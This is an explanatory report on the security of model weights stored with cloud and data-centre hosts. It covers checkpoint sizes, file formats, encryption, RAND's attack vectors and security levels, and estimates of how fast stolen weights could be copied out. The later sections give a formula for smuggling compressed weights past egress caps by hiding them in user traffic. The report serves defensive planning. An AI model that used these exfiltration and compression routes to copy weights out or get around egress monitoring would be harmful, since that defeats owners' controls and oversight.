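# Security risks of storing machine learning models in third-party clouds and data centres

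## What is stored, where it is held and who can reach it

A trained machine learning model is a set of files. Most of their bulk is weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Many organisations keep these files with another company, the model's host. They either rent storage and processors from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, or install their own machines in a building that the host runs. Large AI developers do the same. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the firms that give up physical control of the hardware their models run on, and an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists AWS, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies that supply Anthropic's computing.

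The owner of a model stored with a third party risks theft, tampering and loss. Theft means copying the files without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration. An intruder might find an access key that an engineer left in public code and download the weights overnight. The owner still has the originals and may not notice the theft. Jain and colleagues point out that the thief can then run the model, adapt it or sell access to it at almost no further cost.

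Tampering means changing the files. A contractor with permission to overwrite a hospital's model could replace it with a copy that contains a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chose.

Loss means the owner can no longer get the files at all, and it can happen without an attacker. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of how to train one large language model efficiently, saved the full training state to a disk inside the training machine because that took only about 70 seconds. The study accepted that the saved state would be lost if the machine was replaced.

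### The files and their sizes

Developers commonly store each of a model's weights, or parameters, as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes up 140 GB and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copies that serve users can be smaller. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran several models in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, in which 70 billion parameters would take 70 GB and roughly 35 GB respectively.

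A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the extra data that a developer needs to resume training after a crash. The extra data takes up more space than the weights because Adam, the most common procedure for adjusting weights during training, keeps two running statistics for every parameter (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, 2026). In mixed-precision training, where the model computes with 16-bit numbers, the software also keeps a more exact 32-bit master copy of each weight. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 bytes per parameter for the working weight and 12 bytes for the master copy and the two statistics. For 70 billion parameters, that makes 140 GB of working weights and 840 GB of extra data, or 980 GB in total. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on making checkpoints smaller, also reports that a checkpoint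 is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

Checkpoints typically take 14 bytes per parameter, but real ones vary, mostly downwards. The training software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) leaves out the 16-bit copy and saves 12 bytes per parameter, so the checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters is 1,863 GiB (about 2,000 GB). *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a way to keep Adam's two statistics in 4 or even 2 bytes instead of 8. The 980 GB checkpoint would shrink to 700 or 560 GB if it were saved at that precision. Andersen and colleagues measured 18 GiB for a model of about 3 billion parameters, or roughly 6 bytes per parameter. The checkpoint in *FlashNext-RL* took 923 GB, about four times the roughly 225 GB of weights used for serving.

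A thief who only wants to use the model needs to copy only the 140 GB file, so the size of that file determines how hard the theft is. An owner in the middle of a training run has to pay to back up all 980 GB, because restarting without Adam's statistics can make training unstable, as *LLMTailor* warns. Developers also write checkpoints frequently. Andersen and colleagues calculated that saving that 3-billion-parameter model every 100 training steps writes 18 to 23 TB a day, and any old copies that nobody deletes have to be guarded too.

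The checkpoint contents itemised in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* also include the run's configuration and a manifest of its training data. Together with the other bookkeeping, these take up less than a tenth of a gigabyte, but a competitor would learn a good deal from them about how the developer trained the model.

Adapters, which are small files of additional weights that customise a larger model, are usually stored alongside it. An adapter with 100 million parameters takes up 200 MB at 2 bytes per parameter. If the larger model is public, the adapter may be the only part that a competitor lacks.

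Training data varies widely in size. The datasets that Andersen and colleagues used included a set of 52,002 written instructions for fine-tuning, which took up 11 to 20 MiB depending on the format, and a collection of 365 million web texts, which took up 460 GiB. If the data includes medical records or customers' messages, its theft harms people who had no say in where it was stored.

Customers also store credentials in the cloud, including passwords, access keys, tokens and encryption keys. In Google Cloud's *Deploy open models with a custom vLLM container*, a guide to running a model on Google's machines, the serving program uses an access token, a short string of characters, to fetch a model from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. An attacker who obtains such a token can gain access to everything it unlocks.

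### Pickle, safetensors and hashes

Whether a model file is safe to open depends on its format. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, saves files by default in pickle, a Python format that can record almost any Python object. Andersen and colleagues note that this flexibility allows a pickle file to contain code that can run when someone loads the file. Tampering can then lead directly to theft, because the attacker's code runs on the owner's machine with that machine's credentials.

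Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, prevents this because its files hold only arrays of numbers and a short header with their names, shapes and positions, with no code to execute. The format does not protect against wrong numbers, however, so a file can be valid even if the model's weights contain a backdoor.

An owner can detect changes to a model's numbers by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, before upload and comparing it with one computed before use. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file is 200 MB or 980 GB, and changing any single bit of the file changes the hash. The comparison works only if an attacker cannot also replace the reference hash, so publishers have begun to attach cryptographic signatures to hashes, a practice called model signing. A matching hash also does not show that the original file was sound.

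### Kinds of hosting

In a public cloud, the provider owns the buildings and machines and shares them among many customers, called tenants. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US standards institute's reference text, lists this pooling as one of the defining features of a cloud. The provider assigns and reassigns physical machines as demand changes, so the customer generally neither controls nor knows the exact location of what it rents, though it may be able to choose a country, a state or a data centre. The customer of a storage service sees a bucket, which is a named container for files, and a file's address within it. The provider decides which disk and room hold the file, and may move it.

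In colocation, the customer rents space in a shared data centre but owns the machines and knows which cage they are in. The host provides the building, power, cooling and guards. It normally has no account on the machines, but its staff and contractors can physically reach them. Mell and Grance define a "private cloud" only by one organisation's exclusive use of it. A third party may still own and run the equipment, on the customer's premises or elsewhere, so the term does not show who controls the machines.

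Public model repositories such as Hugging Face exist mainly to distribute files. Theft is hardly a concern for a model that its owner has published there, but tampering is a serious one, since an altered file can reach everyone who downloads it. An owner who keeps the model on its own site does not have to trust a host, but must itself pay for guards, backup power and a second building.

A cloud provider and its customer divide responsibility for security by contract. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers everything from the buildings and hardware up to the software that splits a physical machine into virtual ones. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which involves different tasks depending on the service. Someone who rents a virtual machine must patch its operating system and configure its firewall. Someone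 who rents only storage leaves those tasks to AWS but remains responsible for the data, the choice of encryption and the permissions. Each party therefore depends on work done by the other. The customer learns about the provider's physical controls mainly from compliance documents, and the provider will give an outsider access to a model if the customer's permissions allow it.

### From the bucket to the GPU

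Encryption protects a file differently in each of three states. AWS's *Protecting data with encryption* defines data in transit as data on its way to or from the storage service, and data at rest as data on the disks in its data centres. Data in use, the third state, is data that a processor is working on.

Suppose the owner of the 140 GB model uploads it to an AWS bucket. The owner's computer and the storage service agree on temporary keys and encrypt the connection with TLS, the protocol that also secures websites, so an eavesdropper on the network sees only scrambled data. The service receives the file in readable form unless the owner encrypted it beforehand.

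AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* explains that since January 2023 the storage service has automatically encrypted every new file as it writes it to disk. It encrypts each file with its own key and encrypts that key with a root key. Amazon manages all of these keys by default. A thief who pulls a disk out of a rack therefore gets nothing useful. But the service decrypts files for anyone who presents valid permissions, and AWS states that such a person will notice no difference between encrypted and unencrypted files. The same is true of anyone using a presigned link, a web address that carries its own permission. Default encryption at rest therefore doesn't protect against stolen credentials, which are arguably a likelier problem than stolen disks.

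The customer can change who holds the key. Customers can use keys in AWS's separate key service, where they set the rules for each key and can track its use in a log. AWS still stores the keys, but an intruder now needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file. Customers can also supply their own key, which AWS's systems use to encrypt and decrypt the file, although AWS has switched this option off by default for new buckets since April 2026. Only encryption before upload keeps the host out entirely. AWS then receives the file already encrypted and plays no part in decrypting it, according to its *Protecting data by using client-side encryption*. This is close to ideal for a backup, but it only postpones the problem for a model that will run on the host's processors, because the machine that runs the model will need the key.

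The team then records the model in a model registry, a catalogue of its model versions, while the weights stay in the bucket. AWS's *Register a Model Version* describes registry entries that contain the file's address and an approval status, such as "pending manual approval". Its sample code includes no hash of the file, so an approval covers whatever file is at that address, unless another control prevents overwriting. The page also shows how an account that trains models can share them with one that deploys them. The sample policies let the second account read every file in the bucket and use the decryption key, so a break-in at either account exposes the model.

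Deployment often creates another copy of the model. Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference* explains that when a customer registers a model stored in a bucket with Google's model-serving platform, Google copies the files to a second bucket that it manages. The customer cannot update this copy, which helps protect it from tampering through the customer's own accounts. The container (the packaged program that will serve the model) runs under an account that can read the copy, so a flaw in that program may expose the weights. An owner who audits only the original bucket would miss both the copy and the account that can read it.

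Finally, the program loads the weights into the machine's main memory and sends them over an internal connection called PCIe to the memory of the GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic. By this point the storage service has removed its encryption. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, point out that on ordinary machines the weights are unencrypted both in main memory and on the connections between chips, where a sufficiently privileged party can read them. Jain and colleagues observe that a serving system loads the weights once, at start-up, and keeps them in GPU memory while it answers possibly millions of requests. Common software stores the weights in large, regular blocks, which makes a raw copy of the memory comparatively easy to turn back into a model.

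Trusted execution environments are the main attempt to extend encryption to data in use. They are protected areas of a processor that the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory too, but Jain and colleagues write that the weights are unencrypted there, behind access controls, so someone with a hardware probe could still recover them. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the protection worked, so their paper is weak evidence on this point.

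### Who can reach the model

Jain and colleagues identify three positions from which an attacker might reach a running model without breaking into its serving software: another machine on the same network, such as a neighbouring tenant's; another GPU on the same high-speed connections; and physical access to the hardware. Anyone who can reach the stored copies is also a potential attacker.

| Who | What they could read or change | What narrows their reach |
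|---|---|---|
| Owner's staff | Any copy that their permissions cover, in plain form | Fewer permissions; separate rules for keys |
| Host's staff | Files whose keys the host manages; memory of running machines. The host's internal controls decide who can do this in practice | Encryption before upload; trusted execution environments |
| Other tenants | Nothing by design; possibly memory or network traffic if the separation between customers fails | Machines that the owner shares with nobody |
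| Outside intruders | Whatever a stolen credential or a software flaw opens | Short-lived credentials; logs that somebody reads |
| People in the building | Scrambled data on disks; plain data in running machines. They can also unplug, damage or remove equipment | Guards, locked cages, copies in another building |
| Governments with jurisdiction | Whatever they can compel the host or the owner to hand over | Keys that the host does not have, which does not help if the order goes to the owner |

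The table lists the owner's staff first because they can reach the model without exploiting a flaw or using special equipment. An outsider who has obtained one of their credentials can do the same. An insider, a person with legitimate access who misuses it, may work for either the owner or the host. Most of the encryption described above does little against insiders who work for the owner.

Loss spreads differently from theft. Han and colleagues describe how the failure of a single rack, for example through a power or cooling fault, erases every copy held in its machines' memory, leaving only remote storage to recover from. Keeping more copies in more places protects against this, but each copy is also another one that could be stolen. I know of no arrangement that entirely avoids this trade-off.

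### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on these risks comes in several kinds, each with a typical weakness. Expert assessments cover attacks that nobody has seen in public, but outsiders can rarely check the assessments. Calculations, such as the file sizes above, depend on the accuracy of their inputs, and theoretical results hold only under their stated assumptions. Researchers who test live services find real flaws, but the provider may have fixed them before anyone reads the findings. In laboratory attacks, the researchers usually choose the machine and the conditions. Recorded incidents are the most concrete evidence but probably the least complete, because victims may never notice or report a theft. Official guidance and company documents, including the AWS and Google pages used here, describe how a system ought to work. Owners who must decide now where to put a model face a small version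 of the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe for policymakers in *International AI Safety Report*: early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

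## Expert assessments of how model weights could be stolen

Most discussion of protecting stored models uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. The study lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and defines five levels of security to match. It was written for frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, and covers only theft. A high security level therefore doesn't mean that the owner would notice an altered file or could recover a file lost in a fire.

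### Attack vectors, attackers and security levels

The team read academic papers, government documents and security reports, and interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were national security officials, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The team listed a method of attack, or attack vector, if it found that someone had used the method against a real digital system, even one that held no AI model. It also listed a method if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases that had never become public.

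The 38 vectors fall into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw (4 vectors)
- misusing credentials (4)
- breaking the system that controls access (4)
- going around that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy (3)
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model by training another on its answers (5)
- unusual routes to data, such as wiretaps or the signals that electronic equipment gives off (3)
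- physical access, from planting a device to a military takeover (7)
- suppliers (3)
- people, through bribery, extortion and similar means (5)

An attacker can choose among these routes, so a strong defence against one group does not make up for a weak defence against another.

Nevo and colleagues described each class of attacker by its "operational capacity" (OC), meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation.

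| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
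| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists with state support, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

They then scored every vector for every class from 1 to 5. Each score represents a range of probabilities, from at most 20% up to more than 80%, that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. An operation succeeds if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so a complete theft may take several such steps. If it took three, each with a 70% chance, all three would work about 34% of the time. Ten separate three-step attempts would have a 98.5% chance of at least one complete theft. Both figures assume that the steps and attempts are independent. In practice, a defence that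 stops the first attempt will often stop the tenth as well, so the true figure for ten would be lower.

### Four routes to a model held by a host

The four most important ways a model stored with a third party could be stolen are through stolen credentials, a compromised host or supplier, a corrupted insider, and physical access. The table gives the estimates for the attack vectors on the list that are closest to these four.

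| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Services and equipment the owner uses | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Vendors with access to information | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
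| Bribery, or extortion | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Breaking into protected hardware | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

**Credential theft** is the only one of the four methods that amateurs have a fair chance of using. An intruder can look for exposed keys or persuade an employee to hand over a password. The first account may not have access to the model, so the intruder then tries to widen its permissions. Nevo and colleagues put the chance of success at this step at 40–60% for a lone professional and over 80% for a crime syndicate. The attack can start far from the model. RAND gives the example of the breach at LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, even though a fix had been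 available for more than two years.

**A compromised host or supplier** is harder to place, because the list has no separate entry for cloud providers. A host fits the entry for services the owner uses, which scores 60–80% for a crime syndicate, and often also the entry for vendors with access to the owner's information, which scores 20–40%. Both entries cover suppliers of every kind, so neither distinguishes a large cloud provider from a small one. At the lowest security level, SL1, the study treats a cloud host as an advantage. RAND's benchmark for that level (its list of suggested measures) relies on cloud providers' data centres for physical security, and Nevo and colleagues observe that organisations gain several protections simply by using modern platforms.

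Bribery and extortion are out of reach for a lone hacker but likely to work for a crime syndicate. States can also get their own agent hired, and the study estimates the chance of success at 40–60% for OC4 and over 80% for OC5. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though the SL2 benchmark is not designed to stop them. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Storing weights with a third-party host adds a risk from staff whom the owner did not choose and cannot vet.

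**Physical access** attacks vary widely in difficulty. Planting a small device is fairly easy, with an estimated 20–40% chance of success even for an amateur. Nevo and colleagues mention a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a machine. An armed break-in has an estimated chance of at most 20% for a crime syndicate, but 60–80% for a top-priority state operation. Getting into the building isn't enough if the hardware resists tampering, as the last row of the table shows.

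These estimates mostly assume a foreign state acting in secret. Nevo and colleagues warn that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Choosing a data centre in another country makes that country's government a possible attacker, and the scores do not reflect this.

### What SL3 and SL5 require

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. In RAND's benchmark for SL3, the owner keeps the weights on dedicated devices under central control, in a data centre that is guarded or locked at all times and frequently searched for intruders and hidden equipment. Staff use the model through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions can require more than one person's approval. The owner also runs a programme to detect insiders, hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and sets decoys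 for intruders. An attacker should have to get through two independent layers of security. The benchmark allows for a cloud network, so an owner could in principle reach SL3 with a third-party host if the host's guards and searches are good enough.

SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, trusted execution environments where available, and two more layers. SL5 requires eight layers, and all weights outside production use sit on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters is supervised. Software and hardware come only from the owner or from extremely reliable suppliers. It is hard to see how an ordinary public cloud, with its shared machines, could meet these conditions.

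Protection at SL5 also makes accidental loss of the model more likely. The SL5 benchmark places security well above availability and allows no back-up method of recovering an encryption key, so an owner who lost the key would lose the model. Even the more basic advice to keep all copies in a few controlled systems means that fewer copies might survive an accident such as a fire.

Nevo and colleagues thought frontier developers could carry out most of their urgent recommendations, such as cutting the number of people with access, within about a year. They judged that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and gave five years as an example of how long the missing measures might take to develop and deploy, which would mean 2029. They also expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

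The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn SL5 into something companies can build. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to give companies the option by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of deciding to. It therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It places the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building on an isolated network, with a physical cap on the data that can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by a top state.

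### Where leading developers stand

Few outsiders can observe a company's security, so public estimates of it are informal. Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. About a year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3. It credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and capping outgoing data, although Anthropic enforces the cap in the network and SL4 requires it in hardware. The two estimates are consistent with gradual improvement, but neither cites an outside audit.

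In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues found that security varies across the industry, but they did not give a security level. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, although they knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. They think some improvements could come fairly quickly, but that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would likely take years.

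Companies' security plans have been less ambitious than experts would like. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critical reading of such plans, rated OpenAI's at SL2 or slightly better. Nevo blames incentives, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not, and it bears little of the harm from some attacks. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in a future war does not reduce the company's peacetime profits. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, without a deliberate effort SL5 will probably arrive only after companies have automated AI research, when the weights will be worth much more to a thief.

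For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists, including 14 who scored possible priorities at a workshop and seven who judged how hard each would be to carry out. The specialists ranked a national deterrence strategy as most important. Under this strategy, the US government would decide in advance how to respond to a state that stole or sabotaged AI systems, and would publish part of that policy. Trusted execution environments came fourth. A "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device to hold the weights, came eighth, two years after RAND had called for something similar. None of these three was among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Shared resources, incident plans and standards for simulated attacks scored better on that measure.

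Three of the authors have a financial interest in that ranking because they work for Irregular, a company that sells simulated attacks and security audits to AI developers. They disclose that several recommendations could expand the company's market. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias.

A thief may also want the methods that produced a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2024 framework to these methods, or "algorithmic insights", and identified 44 attack vectors and five security levels specific to them. An insight can be a few sentences long, so a limit on outgoing data that would slow the theft of a 140 GB file does not protect it. It can also exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads at the same time. The 20 experts who took part considered leaks through people highly feasible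 for every class of attacker, because an employee can give an insight away in casual conversation.

Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight is of no use until the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but it can then improve every model the thief trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Code and internal documents stored in the same third-party cloud as the weights may therefore deserve as much protection as the weights.

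### How far to trust the ratings

Nobody has checked the 2024 scores against a record of real attempts to steal models. Nevo and colleagues call them a rough "center of mass" of opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, so some scores may rest on only a few people's views. The experts broadly agreed about ordinary digital attacks and the weaker classes of attacker, but their answers varied widely on suppliers, physical access and the recruitment of insiders. The ratings are therefore more reliable for stolen credentials than for these three routes, where using a third-party host makes the most difference.

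Secrecy makes the scores hard to correct. Many of the national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo and colleagues conclude that their estimates may be too low, which is plausible, but their method could also push scores up. They disregarded opinions that contradicted the evidence, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible when attackers had already carried it out. Public cases can hardly ever disprove a claim that an attack is easy, so this filter would mostly remove opinions that understate how feasible attacks are.

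The study is also inconsistent about how many attacks only states can carry out. Its summary gives "about a dozen" and its main text gives eight, while the published scores yield nine. The discrepancy matters little in practice, but it shows that the experts' judgements define the boundary between SL3 and SL4 only loosely.

Some scores are probably out of date because they describe early 2024, when Nevo and colleagues gave a lone professional a 20–40% chance of finding and using a previously unknown software flaw. AI systems have since become much better at this work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Weaker attackers can now do some of what Nevo and colleagues expected only from stronger ones.

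The later documents are not independent confirmation either. Nevo and Lahav helped write both the 2024 study and the 2026 agenda. Vijay Bolina, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, advised on the 2024 study, co-wrote the agenda and contributed to the SL5 draft. Phil Venables, who held the same post at Google Cloud, contributed to all three. These people are well informed, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An owner can reasonably use the ratings to decide which threats to deal with first, but shouldn't treat them as measured probabilities.

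### Whether anything can keep out a top state

The experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers. RAND records opinions ranging from the view that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation.

Much in the study supports the sceptics. A model that serves customers has to answer requests over a network, so its weights must be on connected machines for as long as the service runs. Many people and suppliers can affect those machines. The most capable states hold stocks of software flaws that defenders don't know about, can wait for years, and have already paid for most of their tools, so one more operation costs them comparatively little. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that protecting a model that interacts with the internet against such an attacker was infeasible. They also define SL5 cautiously. Systems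 at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

Advocates of stronger security reply that it can be worthwhile without being perfect. Thiergart thought in 2025 that work on SL5 was about three years late, but still argued that companies could make attacks far more expensive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly aims to raise the time needed for a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, which gives the owner more chances to notice it.

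A model loses value during a slow theft. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, so a thief who needs longer than that may end up with a model no better than a free one.

Nevo and colleagues estimate that a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A defence that only a top-priority operation could defeat will therefore protect most models, even if it would fail against a state determined to steal one in particular. This seems to me the best argument for SL4, and it holds even if SL5 is never achievable.

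Delaying theft by capping outgoing data is less useful against an attacker who wants to do damage, because a cap does not prevent sabotage. Thiergart points out that a state whose own models had caught up would have little need to steal a rival's weights but good reason to sabotage them.

For most owners the dispute has little practical importance. A hospital's diagnostic model is unlikely to be among any state's top priorities for theft, and the experts largely agreed on how to defend against criminals and opportunists. They disagreed heatedly about limits on the data leaving systems with access to the weights. Some considered such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Part of that disagreement is a matter of arithmetic, since file size and connection speed determine how long it takes to copy the weights.

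## Calculations of how fast a model can be copied out of a data centre

A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second could move the 140 GB model in about 19 minutes. A model's size therefore protects it only if copying is made much slower. An egress limit is meant to do this by capping how much data may leave a system in a given time. How well it works depends partly on how small a thief can make the file.

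Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculated how long such a slow theft would take. They assume that an intruder has broken into the servers that answer users' requests and can read the unencrypted weights. They do not consider how the intruder got in, and they exclude anyone who could carry a drive out of the building. They also assume that the owner caps outgoing traffic at roughly what customers need and checks that it has the expected format. The intruder therefore hides pieces of the weights in ordinary traffic to accounts it controls, and tries to finish before the owner notices.

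### The formula and a worked example

The time needed is

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

where:

- T is the number of days it takes to copy the whole model
- M is the size of the model in bits before compression
- c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original, so 1 means no compression
- E is the number of bits the service sends to an average user each day
- N is the number of accounts the intruder uses each day
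- s is the share of those accounts' traffic that can carry hidden data

The number of days needed to copy the model, T, is the amount of data the thief has to send divided by the amount the thief can send in a day. If the owner has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)^T.

The paper uses the example of a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4, with an assumed 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, so its size M is 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 TB. In the text-only case, each user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or 240,000 bits. The intruder controls 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users. Brown and colleagues thought a larger share would easily attract suspicion. A tenth of the traffic can carry hidden data, so the intruder can extract 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10^9 bits, or 600 MB, a day.

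At that rate, copying the uncompressed model out takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the thief can compress it to 1/32 of its size, copying takes about 188 days. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, this compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25% to about 83%.

Both times fall sharply if the service also sends images, because one 1.5 MB image contains 50 times as many bits as ten pages of text. The table applies the formula to the four kinds of service in the paper.

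| What an average user receives each day | Bits per user | Time without compression | Time at 1/32 of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 12.24 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 242.64 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 9.24 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

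With one image a day, the thief's chance of success is already 89% without compression and rises to 99.6% with it, so compression mainly reduces the owner's time to respond. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes leaks that finish before people can intervene, those that last for days or weeks, and those so slow that the model may be worthless by the end. The text-only theft without compression clearly belongs to the slowest group. The compressed theft with images would give the security team less than four days.

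The image, voice and video figures assume a fast connection between the servers holding the language model's weights and the machines that send these media to users. An owner can limit that connection too, by keeping the language model physically separate from the systems that assemble the final output, as Brown and colleagues suggest. A thief could then take data out only at the rate the language model itself needs.

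### What the answer depends on

Several of the inputs are rough guesses, and T changes in proportion to each. For the amount of text, the paper cites a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Spread over 100 million users, that is 1,000 words each, a fifth of what the calculation assumes. At that rate, the text-only theft would take five times as long. But people who use AI agents all day may now receive far more than the assumed ten pages.

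Smaller models take less time to steal. An attacker using the same 200,000 accounts could copy out the 140 GB model in 233 days, or in about a week if it were compressed to 1/32 of its size. A 200 MB adapter would take eight hours without any compression.

Few model owners have 100 million users. Suppose a hospital runs the 140 GB model on a server that sends out 1,000 answers of 500 words a day, and caps outgoing traffic at that level. An intruder who could hide data in a tenth of that traffic would need almost 1,300 years to copy the model out, or 40 years with compression. A strict cap on a small service therefore gives very good protection against this kind of theft, unless there is a second copy in a storage bucket with no cap.

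The daily chance of detection is probably the least certain input. Brown and colleagues call it "highly situational" and chose 0.1% because they expect attackers to keep it low. Raising it to 1% reduces the chance of success for the compressed text-only theft from 83% to 15%.

They also assume that this chance, p, stays the same however much data the intruder sends, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If p rose in proportion to the traffic instead, an intruder who doubled the number of accounts would halve the time needed, T, but double p. For small values of p, (1 − p)^T is close to e^(−pT), so the chance of success would hardly change. Compression would still help, because it reduces the total amount of data the intruder has to send. The paper may therefore overstate the danger from large numbers of accounts and from image traffic, but its argument about compression still holds.

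The calculation also leaves out the work of compressing the weights. The intruder would have to do this on the owner's servers, where the owner might notice the extra activity.

### How far a thief can compress a model

Companies that serve models in 8-bit or 4-bit formats need the compressed model to run quickly, which limits the compression methods they can use. A thief only has to unpack the model once and can then repair some of the damage from compression with further training.

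Brown and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest pattern from a shared list, so the file mostly records which pattern goes where. After unpacking the model, they briefly trained it again. They used two small public models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and compared their results with AQLM, a leading compression method for models that must still run efficiently. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%.

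| Model | Bits per parameter | Score with the thief's method | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5) | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5) | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

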